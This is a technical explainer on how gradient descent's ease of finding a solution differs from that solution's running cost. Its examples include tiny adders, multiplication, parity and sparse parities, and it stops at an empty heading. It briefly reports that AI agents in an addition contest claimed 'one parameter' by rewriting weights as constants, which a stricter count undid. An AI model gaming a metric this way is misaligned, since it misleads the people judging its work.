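# Learnability versus execution cost of solutions found by gradient descent

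## What are the different costs of a learned solution?

A neural network computes a mathematical function using many adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in numbers that represent an image, a sentence or an arithmetic problem, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed operation to the totals. It repeats this layer by layer to produce an output. With different weights, the same network computes a different function. Training searches for weights that make the output right, usually by gradient descent.

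Gradient descent reduces the loss, a single number that grows as the network's outputs on a set of training examples move away from the correct ones. If w stands for all the weights and L(w) for the loss, one step replaces w by w − η∇L(w). The gradient ∇L(w) lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Each step therefore moves the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the loss. Training starts from random weights and repeats the step thousands or millions of times, usually with a gradient estimated from a small batch of examples. The procedure uses only the gradient at the current weights and never compares two finished networks to pick the better one.

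Many settings of the weights can bring the loss equally low. Some produce different outputs on inputs outside the training examples. Others produce the same output on every possible input but compute it differently. For example, one network might add two numbers and double the sum, which takes two operations, while another doubles each number and then adds, which takes three. A solution is a setting of the weights that does the task, together with the method of computation those weights carry out. A circuit is the part of a trained network that carries out one identifiable computation.

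The inductive bias of training is whatever makes it settle on one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, treats it as a basic lesson of machine learning that every learning algorithm needs an inductive bias, and that any such bias helps in some circumstances and fails in others. Descriptions of gradient descent's bias tend to use words like "simple", "cheap" and "efficient". Those words cover at least five different quantities, and a solution can be low on one and very high on another.

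### Five costs

Execution cost is what it takes to run a solution on one input. The simplest measure is the total number of operations. Another is serial depth, the number of steps that must run one after another however many processors are available, which determines the minimum delay. For language models that write out their reasoning before answering, a further measure is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) they generate. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) use this number as a rough measure of execution cost on given hardware. They also found that the obvious definition of solving time, the expected length of the written reasoning, gives degenerate values, so they constructed a more careful one.

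Execution cost depends on the implementation and the kind of machine it runs on, so for the function itself we can only ask what the lowest execution cost of any implementation would be. A feedforward network, in which the signal passes once through a fixed stack of layers, performs the same number of multiplications whatever its weights are, so two solutions inside the same network have the same raw operation count. They can still differ in how much of the network the working circuit occupies, how many layers it needs and, where the model writes tokens, how many it writes.

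Learnability is how easily gradient descent reaches a solution from random starting weights. Experimenters measure it by the training steps or examples needed, or by the share of runs that succeed. It is a property of the architecture (the layout of units and connections), training data and optimizer (the exact rule for updating the weights) together, rather than of the function or its implementation. Changing any of these three can make an easy function hopeless to learn. Learnability differs from expressivity, which is whether any setting of the weights computes the function, even if training would never find it. Small networks can express some functions that gradient descent provably will not find in any reasonable time.

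Description length is the number of bits needed to specify a solution. For a function, this is the length of the shortest program that computes it, called its Kolmogorov complexity, which depends only on the function once a programming language is fixed. For a trained network, it is the number of bits needed to write down the weights, which is a property of the implementation. The number of weights is a poor guide to this length. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) point out in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that a randomly initialised network has weights of very low complexity, because the random seed and the number generator are enough to reproduce them. On their account, training then gradually makes the weights harder to describe. Memorising an example saves about as many bits in describing the data as it adds to the description of the weights,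 whereas finding a real regularity saves more than it adds.

Weight norm measures the overall size of the weights, usually as the sum of their squares or the root of that sum. It depends on the particular setting of the weights, so two networks that carry out the same method can have different norms. For example, the common "ReLU" unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes a positive input through unchanged. Multiplying the weight leading into such a unit by 10 and dividing the weight leading out of it by 10 therefore leaves the network's output the same. If both weights were 1, this change raises the sum of their squares from 2 to 100.01.

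Weight-space volume is the share of all possible weight settings that compute a given function, or that reach a given loss. It depends on the architecture and on how the weights are randomly drawn. For example, suppose a single unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than zero. Both weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. The unit computes "x₁ or x₂" when both weights are positive, which happens in a quarter of draws. It copies x₁ when w₁ is positive and w₂ is negative but smaller in size, which happens in an eighth. "Or" therefore has twice the volume of copying, although copying needs only one of the two inputs.

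### Divisibility by three

The differences are easier to see in a less trivial task. The input is a 16-bit number, from 0 to 65,535, and the output is 1 if the number is divisible by 3 and 0 if not.

One method is a lookup table with 65,536 one-bit entries, one for each possible input. On a computer that can jump to any address in its memory, looking up an answer takes a single step.

Another is a loop that reads the bits from left to right and keeps track only of the remainder. Appending a bit b to a binary number doubles the number and adds b, so the remainder r becomes the remainder of 2r + b after division by 3. With three possible remainders and two possible bits, the whole rule fits in a table of six entries. For the number 45, which is 101101 in binary after its leading zeros, the remainder runs 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 0, and the final 0 means that 45 is divisible by 3. The loop always takes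 16 steps, which must run in order because each uses the remainder from the one before.

The third method removes most of the sequential steps. The powers of two leave alternating remainders of 1 and 2 when divided by 3, so each 1-bit contributes either 1 or 2 to the remainder, depending on its position. A tree can add these contributions in pairs, discarding multiples of 3 along the way. It does eight additions in parallel, then four, then two, then one, for a total of 15 additions at a depth of 4. For 45, the nonzero contributions are 1, 1, 2 and 2, which add up to 6, so the remainder is again 0.

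| Method | Stored description | Operations per input | Serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 65,536 bits | 1 | 1 |
| Three-state loop | six-entry rule (12 bits) plus a few instructions | 16 | 16 |
| Pairwise tree | nine-entry addition rule (18 bits) plus a pairing scheme | 15 | 4 |

The table uses the fewest total operations and has the least depth, but its description is at least hundreds of times longer than the others. The loop and the tree use nearly the same number of operations, but the tree has a quarter of the loop's depth. The table suits someone who needs an answer quickly and has memory to spare, while the loop is better for sending the method over a slow connection.

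The ranking also depends on the machine. A feedforward network cannot jump to a memory address, so the direct way to build the lookup table into one is to give every multiple of 3 its own detector unit, which switches on only for that number. There are 21,846 multiples of 3 in the range and each detector reads 16 bits, so a single answer takes 349,536 multiplications before the network combines the detectors' outputs. The network is still only two layers deep, but the lookup table, which took the fewest total operations on an ordinary computer, now takes by far the most. The tree suits a feedforward network better, although without shared weights the network has to hold 15 separate copies of the addition rule, which lengthens the description. The loop suits a recurrent network, which applies the same weights at each step.

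None of the three costs in the table determines which method gradient descent would reach. That depends on the architecture, the training examples and the optimizer, and finding out requires either running the training or proving something about it. The input format matters too. If the network received the number in base 3 instead of binary, the answer would depend only on the last digit, which is a different learning problem. The size of the training set also matters. A network that memorizes the answers for 10,000 of the numbers has no stored answers for the other 55,536, while a network that has learned the loop's rule gets all of them right. Both have the same loss on the 10,000 training examples. The table omits weight norm and weight-space volume because neither has a value until someone chooses the network.

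### Trading length against time

Theoretical computer science studied the tradeoff between short programs and fast ones long before anyone asked about it for neural networks. The basic measure is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program d for which U(d) = x. Here U is a fixed universal machine, one that can run any program. Allender reviews the properties of K in *Vaughan Jones, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the New Complexity Landscape around Circuit Minimization*. Swapping one universal machine for another changes K(x) by at most a constant, which matters little for long strings but can matter for a task as small as divisibility on 16 bits. K is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can work out K(x) for every x. It doesn't account for running time either, so a program that takes a billion years counts as just as simple as an equally short one that finishes at once.

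Leonid Levin defined a complexity measure that accounts for both a program's length and its running time. His measure Kt(x) is the smallest value of |d| + log t over all programs d that output x within t steps, where |d| is the length of d in bits. With logarithms to base 2, adding one bit to the program increases this sum as much as doubling the running time.

The divisibility task shows how little Kt increases with running time. The function's truth table, the list of its outputs for every input in order, is 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, and so on for 65,536 entries. A very short program can print the table by repeating the block 1, 0, 0. It needs about 65,536 steps, whose base-2 logarithm is 16, so Kt is at most the length of the program plus 16. A program that instead runs the three-state loop on every number in turn takes about a million steps, which is 16 times as many, but the logarithm rises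 by only four bits, to 20. A program that stores the whole table has to contain all 65,536 bits, and no saving in time could make up for that.

Allender also describes a stricter related measure, KT, which adds the running time itself instead of its logarithm and requires the program to produce only one entry of the table at a time. This reverses the order of the two short programs. The loop finds any entry in 16 steps, while the block-writer may need 65,536 because it has to count along the pattern.

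Levin's Kt also measures, in effect, how long a program takes to find, for a learner that tries all programs blindly and gives the short ones more time. Levin and Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of universal prediction, showed that a single universal solver can compete with every specialised one. As Achille and Soatto state the result, if a program A of length ℓ solves a problem in time T, the universal solver finds a solution in time at most 2^ℓ × T. The logarithm of that bound is ℓ + log T, which is Levin's sum. For a program of 100 bits, 2^ℓ is already about 10^30. Gradient descent cannot be searching this way, since it finds networks with billions of weights in months. We therefore have no reason to expect solutions that are easy for Levin's search to find to be easy for gradient descent too.

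Jürgen Schmidhuber turned the same trade-off into a probability distribution called the speed prior, which he presented in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* and published separately in 2002. A prior assigns probabilities to possible data before any data have come in. Schmidhuber postulated that all the strings that take longer than t steps to compute should together receive a probability inversely proportional to t. In the formula that Herrmann and Schmidhuber give, a program of length ℓ that finishes after t steps adds 2^(−2ℓ)/t to the probability of its output. Doubling the running time halves the contribution, and one more bit of length cuts it to a quarter. The probability of a string x is at most 2^(−Kt(x)). Because length still reduces the probability so sharply, *The New AI* overstates the contrast when it presents the prior as based on the fastest description of an object instead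 of the shortest. Writers on AI alignment have since extended the name to any preference for fast programs.

A prior that favours fast programs can be very slow to compute. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proves that Schmidhuber's prior cannot be computed in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The same holds for the paper's own variant, for which the general upper bound on computation time was doubly exponential.

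The minimum circuit size problem is about execution cost, though its definition doesn't mention programs or running time. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates such as AND, OR and NOT, without loops, and its size is usually the number of gates. Given the truth table of a function and a number s, the problem is to decide whether some circuit of at most s gates computes the function. Each gate appears in the circuit's description and does one operation per input, so a small circuit has a short description and takes few operations to run, though its serial depth is a separate quantity. Description length and number of operations differ only when a loop or some other mechanism uses the same part more than once, as in the three-state method.

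Ilango (2023), in *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle*, traced the question of whether minimum circuit size is NP-complete back to Levin's early work, called it open, and offered new evidence that the answer is yes. NP is the class of problems whose proposed answers a computer can check quickly, and a problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all the others. A learner faces a slightly different version of the problem, because it sees only some of the inputs. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) defines this version as deciding whether some circuit of at most s gates gives the required output for every input on a list. Allender reports a proof that it is NP-complete. Finding the smallest circuit that fits the training data is thus, in the worst case, as hard as anything in NP. Gradient descent on a network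 of reasonable size finishes in reasonable time, so it would be surprising if it solved that task in general. The worst case may never come up, though, for the functions that people train networks on.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) calls an agent bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well, in a given set of environments, as any other program that could run on the same machine, with computing time counted against it. The paper's example is tournament chess on a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory. Only a finite number of programs fit, so at least one must have the best expected score, though nobody knows which. Similarly, a network architecture is a fixed machine and its weights are the program, so some setting of the weights must be the best the architecture allows. Whether training comes close to it is an open question. Russell and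 Subramanian proved that a learned agent comes close to the ideal, but only by assuming a learning algorithm that nearly always finds almost the best rule for each running time, which gradient descent is not guaranteed to do.

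## Does gradient descent miss solutions that are cheap to run?

Gradient descent sometimes misses solutions that take little compute to run. The direct evidence comes from tasks where someone has produced a small working network, either by writing its weights by hand or by using a special training scheme, but ordinary training from random weights fails to find it. This evidence is most convincing when both networks have the same architecture and differ only in their weights. The networks in these experiments are small and learn a single task from scratch. Current frontier models are far larger and start from broad training on text, so a failure in a two-layer network does not mean that they would fail too.

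### The smallest adder

Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard (2026), a public contest to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. A transformer is the kind of network behind current language models. It reads a sequence of tokens, and its attention heads move information between them. At each position, a head averages values from that position and earlier ones, counting the positions that match best most heavily. The contest grew out of a test in which Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to train the smallest adder they could. Claude Code's adder had 6,080 parameters (also called weights), and Codex's had 1,644.

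A contest entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random additions right. It must use attention and write the answer one digit at a time, reading each digit back in before it produces the next. The code around the network has to be general enough to run any transformer, so contestants cannot do the carrying in Python instead of in the network. The contest has two categories, one for weights set by hand and one for weights found by a general-purpose training algorithm.

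In April 2026, the smallest hand-coded adder entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained entry had 62. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained adder with 57, and *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports a hand-coded one with 5, which an AI agent designed in eight minutes from the rules alone. The smallest trained adder therefore has more than eleven times as many parameters as the smallest hand-coded one.

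The five-parameter adder lines up its digits through the layout of its input. The agent wrote both numbers with the units digit first and put a zero after each, so each number takes up eleven places. The position signal is a fixed wave that repeats every eleven places, so the third digits of the first number, the second number and the answer all carry the same signal. An attention head tuned to one phase of the wave picks out the matching digits.

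To write the next digit of the answer, one head averages the two input digits in the current column, and a gain of 2 turns the average into their sum. To find the carry, a second head computes (s − o)/3 for the previous column, where s is the sum of its two input digits and o is the answer digit already written there. If that column produced no carry, o equals s, or s + 1 if the column received a carry, so the result is 0 or −1/3. If it produced a carry, o is 10 or 9 less than s, so the result is 10/3 or 3. A threshold of 1.5 separates the two cases. The network adds the carry to the current sum and places the total on a circle with ten equally spaced points, one for each digit, so a total of 15 lands on the same point as 5.

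When the network adds 47 + 38, the units column gives 7 + 8 = 15, which falls at the same point on the circle as 5. In the next column, the second head outputs (15 − 5)/3, well above the threshold, so the network adds 1 to 4 + 3 and writes 8. The five parameters are the spacing of the digits around the circle, the gain, the threshold, and two numbers that set how sharply the heads select positions and how sharply the threshold switches. The adder made no mistakes on three test sets of 10,010 additions.

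Trained adders use some of the same parts. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition* analyzes a 67-parameter version in which the ten digits lie along an arc of a circle. Attention averages the two input digits, and the height of the average on the arc gives their sum. Two other units then detect whether the sum is at least 10.

Zarechnev reached 57 parameters by shrinking another contestant's 242-parameter adder in twelve steps. Several steps tied weights, so the network uses the same stored numbers in more than one place. Others replaced free parameters with a formula. For example, three parameters now set the positions of all ten digits on the circle, while a plain table would need twenty. The last step, from 67 to 57, used a single block of ten numbers in three parts of the network.

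These changes made the adder small, but they didn't make it easy to train. At 75 parameters, only about one random start in ten succeeded, and the obstacle was the carry. A carry into a column changes the carry out only when the column's two digits add up to 9, which happens in one column out of ten if the digits are random. Five particular columns in a row all add up to 9 in only one random example in 100,000, so random examples hardly ever contain a carry that has to pass through all five.

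Zarechnev's remedy was to make 80% of the early training examples heavy in carries and then lower that share steadily to zero. With this schedule and one parameter fewer, all three random starts succeeded. An earlier scheme had withdrawn the extra carries as soon as accuracy passed 90%, but accuracy then fell, the extra carries returned, and the cycle repeated. Three successes are too few to establish the 100% success rate that Zarechnev reports, and only one random seed is known to work for each of the 57-parameter and 67-parameter versions.

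### What the gap measures

The five-parameter hand-coded adder and the 57-parameter trained adder have different architectures. Ganesan does not report any attempt to train the five-parameter design from random weights, so its existence does not show that gradient descent would miss it. The gap can also grow without any change in gradient descent, because it depends on how few parameters people have managed to use in hand-coded adders. Zarechnev compared the 57-parameter adder with hand-coded ones of 36 to 40 parameters and put the overhead of training at 1.43 times. Against the later hand-coded records of 10 and 5 parameters, the same trained adder has an overhead of 5.7 and 11.4 times.

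People and coding agents chose the architectures on both sides. Gradient descent set the 57 parameters in Zarechnev's network, but deciding which 57 to train took nine research sessions. Those decisions were often based on a trained network. For instance, training had left one row of weights in the 74-parameter version close to zero, so Zarechnev deleted the row. Training had in effect already found a smaller solution inside the larger network. The effects of changes were also hard to predict. Making all the normalisation steps share one set of weights ruined a 170-parameter version but did no harm in the smaller ones.

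How to count parameters is partly a matter of taste. The contestant alexlitz hand-coded an adder that is listed on the leaderboard with 36 parameters. In *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, alexlitz counts 95 if every non-zero weight is included and 36 if identity matrices are free. The code, *TinyAdder*, also includes a 9-parameter version, described there as pushing the rules. AdderBoard counts a tied weight once and leaves out fixed position signals. The rules of a rival contest, given in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, also count frozen weights and stored constants, which could raise Zarechnev's total by ten for its frozen position values. Ganesan's agents exploited this looseness in a later session, where they "reached one parameter" by rewriting four of the five weights as constants in the program. A stricter count brought the total back to five.

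A solution may also be hard to learn because it needs high numerical precision. The 36-parameter adder keeps the running sum in a single number and repeatedly picks the largest digit that still fits into what remains. That number needs at least eleven decimal digits of precision, and the 32-bit format holds only about seven, so the adder runs in double precision. Its designer doubts that a transformer could feasibly learn this method, because the output scores are so large that training would probably be unstable and because practically nobody trains in double precision. No training run supports this opinion, but the reasons are plausible, though they apply more to this design than to small adders in general.

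The number of parameters is only a proxy for how much computation a solution takes to run. Tying weights reduces storage but not arithmetic. For example, Zarechnev's block of ten numbers is used in three places, so it still requires thirty multiplications.

| Adder | Weights | Parameters | Layers | Attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganesan | by hand | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| lokimorty | by hand | 10 | 1 | 1 |
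| alexlitz | by hand | 36 | 2 | 5, then 1 |
| Zarechnev | by training | 57 | 1 | 1 |
| tbukic | by training | 62 | 1 | 1 |

The 36-parameter adder may well take more compute to run than the trained 57-parameter one, because it has two layers and six heads and uses double-precision arithmetic. The five-parameter adder is a better example of a solution that takes little compute, since it has one layer and represents each token as a single number. But the contest measures something closer to the description length of the weights than to the compute needed to run them.

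Repeated runs of one architecture give better evidence. When one random start in ten succeeds at 75 parameters, working weights exist and the other nine runs missed them. *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* (Liu, 2026) gives a similar example, using short convolutions (weighted sums over neighbouring positions) in place of attention. In principle, about ten parameters are enough. Three weights in the ratio 1:10:100 combine the current column with the two before it, and five simple units turn the result into a digit and a carry. This should get 99.5% of additions right, failing only when a carry has to travel further than the window. But Liu found that weights in such a steep ratio are hard to learn and that some units can go dead, so that they output zero for every input and stop receiving a gradient. The network that did learn has 181 parameters, and its first layer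 learned roughly the 1:10:100 ratio of the hand construction. Liu doesn't say how often smaller versions failed.

### Four-digit multiplication

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, removed most of these uncertainties by training one architecture in two ways. They trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer to multiply two four-digit numbers. In one version, each training example at first included the written-out working between the question and the answer. The researchers deleted eight tokens of the working after each pass through the data, until only the question and answer remained. After 13 passes, the network got all 1,000 test products right without writing any steps.

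They then trained an identical network on the same 80,800 problems with only the answers. It got under 1% of the products right, although about 81% of the individual digits were correct, and it did not improve over 60 passes. A larger transformer with 12 layers and 8 heads did no better. Much larger models may still do better, since Bai and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues (2023), whose two-billion-parameter model levelled off at 95%.

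The two small networks do the same number of operations per digit. The first network's final weights would also have scored almost perfectly on the second network's training objective, so plain training missed an available solution that would have taken no more computation to run.

Multiplication is harder than addition because the digits in the middle of the answer depend on many pairs of input digits. If a₀ and b₀ are the units digits, a₁ and b₁ the tens digits and so on, then column k of the answer needs the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k, plus the carry from the column before. Bai and colleagues call this total ĉₖ. Its last digit goes in column k of the answer, and the remaining digits are carried to the next column. For 12 × 34, the totals are 2 × 4 = 8, then 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which leaves 0 and carries 1, then 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408.

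The successful network splits this work between its layers. In the first layer, each head attends to one pair of digits at a time, and the network stores information about their product at the current position. In the second layer, the heads attend to the earlier positions that store the pairs needed for a given digit of the answer. For the third digit, for example, the position of b₂ stores information about a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, and the position of b₀ stores information about a₂b₀. The attention pattern is a shallow tree with pairs of digits as its leaves. Bai and colleagues could also predict ĉₖ from the second layer with a linear formula, far more accurately than in the failed network.

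Under plain training, the network quickly learns the first two digits of the answer, counting from the units, and the last one. It learns the third later but never learns the remaining four. Errors on those four digits still produce gradients, but the loss on them stays flat. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network is stuck in a local optimum, a point where any small change to the weights increases the loss. The flat loss curve doesn't prove this, since the loss could also be falling too slowly to notice. In either case, training failed to reach the solution in the time it had.

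To check their diagnosis, the researchers attached a small linear readout to two heads in the second layer and added a loss term that penalised the squared difference between its output and the true ĉₖ in every column. With this auxiliary loss and no written-out steps, the two-layer network reached 99%. It learned the outer digits first and worked inwards. The resulting attention pattern was similar to the first tree, except that a single head attended to all the relevant digits at once. The readout is used only during training, so it adds no computation when the network is run afterwards.

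Both remedies give the network intermediate results that it would otherwise have to infer from the final answer, which suggests that the difficulty lies in discovering them. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) reports a related failure in modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders. The symbols stood for different numbers in each problem, and a header gave the key. A small transformer learned to decode the symbols perfectly within 1,500 steps, and it learned the arithmetic when the symbols were fixed. But it fell well short when it had to decode the symbols and then do arithmetic with the results.

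Wei (2026) disputes the diagnosis for multiplication in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, arguing that distant digits seem to matter only because researchers write the numbers in a line and use a transformer. Wei instead arranges two binary numbers as a grid, where the cell in row i and column j holds the product of bit i of one number and bit j of the other. At every step, each value moves one row down and one column to the left until it reaches the first column. There, each cell keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the quotient down as a carry. Each step involves only a cell and its immediate neighbours.

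A network with 321 parameters learned this rule in 15 seconds of training. It applies the same weights to every 3-by-3 neighbourhood repeatedly until the grid stops changing. Wei trained it on numbers of two to six bits, and it made no errors when tested on numbers of up to 4,096 bits.

Changing the architecture and the data format clearly made the task easier to learn. That doesn't overturn Bai and colleagues' finding, partly because Wei's network performs an easier task. The grid already contains every product of two bits, so only the adding and carrying remain, and carries are simpler in binary than in decimal. Wei also trained the network on single steps of the correct procedure, which helps at least as much as the written-out working. The two-dimensional layout isn't enough on its own, because transformers that received the same grid learned the single step perfectly but failed when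 they had to repeat it on larger grids.

Gradient descent finds Wei's method easily, but the method takes more computation to run than a transformer. For n-bit numbers, its number of operations grows as n³, by Wei's estimate, compared with n² for a transformer, and its serial depth grows with n.

Wei's own architecture, however, allows a direct comparison between learnability and the computation needed to run the network. A version with 81 parameters learned the full procedure from 3 of 10 random starts, a version with 161 from 9, and the version with 321 from all 10. Almost every weight is used in one multiplication per cell at each step, so the network that learns reliably takes about four times as much computation to run as the smallest one that sometimes works.

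### Earlier cases

Springer and Kenyon had found the same pattern in *It's Hard for Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life* (2020). Conway's Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells in which each cell's next state depends only on its own state and the number of its live neighbours. A small convolutional network with hand-set weights can compute several steps of the game exactly. Networks of that minimal size rarely learned to do this when trained, and reliable learning took substantially more parameters. Flipping the sign of one starting weight could turn a success into a failure. Training on boards with a particular density of live cells raised the success rate sharply, much as extra carries did for the adder.

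Frankle and Carbin's *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) offers a possible reason why larger networks learn more reliably. They trained image classifiers, deleted the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their original random values and trained the reduced networks again. Subnetworks with less than 10 to 20% of the original weights often matched the full network. With fresh random values, the same subnetworks learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. On this account, a large network contains many small ones, and training succeeds if at least one of them starts from favourable weights. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and colleagues, 2020) found that in larger networks the remaining weights must be reset to their values from shortly after the start of training, rather than their original ones. Such subnetworks save computing time only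 on hardware or software that can skip the missing weights.

Ba and Caruana showed in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014) that changing the training targets can also reveal solutions that direct training misses. They trained deep networks, or groups of them, to recognise speech sounds and small images, then trained shallow networks to reproduce the deep networks' raw output scores instead of the original labels. These shallow networks reached accuracies that shallow networks trained on the labels had not, in some cases with about as many parameters as a deep network. So accurate weights existed for a network of low serial depth, but gradient descent had not found them using the labels alone.

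Urban and colleagues, in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016), found that students trained to imitate a deep convolutional teacher on small images needed several convolutional layers to match it, given a similar number of parameters. This result doesn't show whether the shallower students failed because no suitable weights exist or because training missed them. Zarechnev proposes a similar experiment for addition, with the 57-parameter adder as teacher and a smaller network as student. Hand-coded adders with fewer parameters already exist, so if the student had the same architecture as one of them and failed, the failure would show that training had missed a known solution.

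## Why are some cheap functions hard for gradient descent to find?

Bai and colleagues had to use experiments to diagnose why gradient descent fails on multiplication. Gradient descent also fails on parity, a simpler function, but in that case mathematicians can prove much of the explanation.

The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. In the usual learning task, each input consists of d random bits, and the label is the parity of a hidden subset of them. The learner sees inputs and labels and has to work out which bits are in the subset.

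Once the subset is known, the label takes very little computation. An XOR gate gives the parity of two bits, so a Boolean circuit for a subset of k bits needs k − 1 gates, which is at most d − 1. Any function that depends on k bits needs at least that many two-input gates. Arranging the gates as a tree gives a serial depth of at most about log₂ d. The function also has a short description, consisting of a one-line program and d bits that mark the members of the subset.

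Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units on this task. A layer of 3d/2 such units can express any parity, so suitable weights existed. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 no reasonable amount of training made the network better than guessing.

### Nearly the same gradient for every target

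Their explanation is that the gradient hardly depends on which subset is the right one. To see why, write each bit as +1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1, so that a parity becomes a product of bits. Let h(x) be the target parity, p(x) the network's output, and g(x) the list of derivatives of that output with respect to each weight. Take half the squared error as the loss and write E for the average over all inputs x. The gradient is then

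E[p(x)g(x)] − E[h(x)g(x)].

Only the second term depends on the target, and each of its entries is the correlation between h and one of the derivatives gⱼ.

Two different parities have zero correlation. Their product is the parity of the bits that belong to only one of the two subsets. For example, x₁x₂ times x₂x₃ is x₁x₃, because x₂ times itself is always 1. Such a product is +1 for half of all inputs and −1 for the other half, so it averages to zero. The 2^d parities therefore behave like perpendicular unit vectors. The squared correlations of any derivative gⱼ with all of them add up to at most E[gⱼ²], so it can correlate strongly with only a few parities.

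If the target is equally likely to be any of the parities, the average squared correlation is at most E[gⱼ²]/2^d. Summing over all the weights gives the theorem that the variance of the gradient across targets is at most G²/2^d, where G² is the average squared length of g(x). The same bound holds for common classification losses.

With 30 bits, 2^d is about a billion, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target (the signal) has a typical size of at most G/32,768. The sampling error with a batch of B examples is roughly G/√B, which for a batch of 1,000 is about a thousand times larger than the signal. Reducing the error to the size of the signal would take about a billion examples per step, as many as there are possible inputs. With 50 bits, the signal is at most G/2^25, which is smaller than the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic on numbers of size G. A larger network doesn't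 avoid this limit, because the bound holds for every architecture and only G changes.

The bound covers a single step. To extend it to a whole training run, the proofs assume the learner sees each gradient only to within a tiny error. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, restate one such theorem, which says that with errors of order e^(−d/3), any method that uses a polynomial number of gradients does no better than guessing on almost all parities. They point out that this holds only if an adversary chooses the errors, a condition the original statement left out. They also extend the result from the average over all inputs to the average over a finite training set.

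These theorems depend on the subset being hidden. A designer who knew the subset could encode it in the starting weights, so the theorems prove that a family of functions is hard to learn, not that any single parity is.

### Sparse parities

The task is easier if the hidden subset contains only a small number k of the n input bits. For n = 30 and k = 3, there are 4,060 possible subsets instead of about a billion, so the variance bound becomes G²/4,060. The signal is still weak, but it is strong enough to detect during training.

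The standard lower bound for this task comes from the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in 1993. A learner in this model never sees individual examples. Instead, it can query the average of any function of the input and label, and it receives the answer to within a tolerance τ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that each query can test only about 1/τ² candidates because parities are uncorrelated. With a fixed tolerance, the learner therefore needs on the order of n^k queries. A learner that could see individual examples would need only about k log n of them to determine the subset, which is a dozen or so for n = 30 and k = 3.

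A gradient is an average over examples, so this bound suggests that gradient descent also needs about n^k steps. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that ordinary training comes close to that number. They tried fifteen network designs, including one with a single sinusoidal unit, on inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits with k from 2 to 4. With a suitable learning rate, every design reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps from at least a fifth of its random starts. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, although that power increased on larger inputs.

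The analysis begins with a single ReLU unit whose weights are all 1. The unit is active when the sum of the inputs is positive, meaning the majority of the bits are +1. The gradient for weight i is, up to sign, the average of h(x)xᵢ over the inputs that activate the unit. If bit i belongs to the hidden subset, multiplying by xᵢ removes it from the product, leaving a parity of k − 1 bits. Otherwise it adds a bit, giving a parity of k + 1 bits. Majority correlates more strongly with the smaller parity.

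For instance, suppose the input has five bits and the target is x₁x₂. Majority has a correlation of 3/8 with a single bit and −1/8 with a product of three. If the loss rewards agreement between output and label, one step of gradient descent therefore raises the weights of bits 1 and 2 by 3η/16 and lowers the other three by η/16. The first gradient already identifies the right subset, even though a single ReLU unit cannot compute the parity. As n grows, the difference between the two updates shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), so measuring it takes around n^(k−1) examples.

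The error stays near 50% for most of training, while the weights on the relevant bits slowly grow, and then drops suddenly. Barak and colleagues give good evidence that this drop is not a lucky guess after a long blind search. In a million runs, none succeeded unusually early, whereas some blind searches would have. Runs from the same starting weights finished at about the same time even with different data. Widening the network, which would amount to running more blind searches in parallel, stopped helping beyond a certain point. For a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums, they also proved that nearly all of the training time passes before the error falls below 49%. Their theorem for standard two-layer networks is less general than their experiments, since it requires a special starting point and batches of around n^k examples.

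No one has proved that statistical query bounds apply to gradient descent as people use it. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, call the connection a heuristic. They describe a problem where the statistical query bound predicts that the number of examples must grow polynomially with the dimension d, but stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the usual batch-by-batch version) succeeds with a number proportional to log d. They therefore derive lower bounds for SGD directly. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) instead uses the number of candidate parities to derive a lower bound on a network's effective width at the start of training. Effective width counts units that respond almost identically as one, so adding near-duplicates to a layer doesn't increase it.

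### Partial solutions

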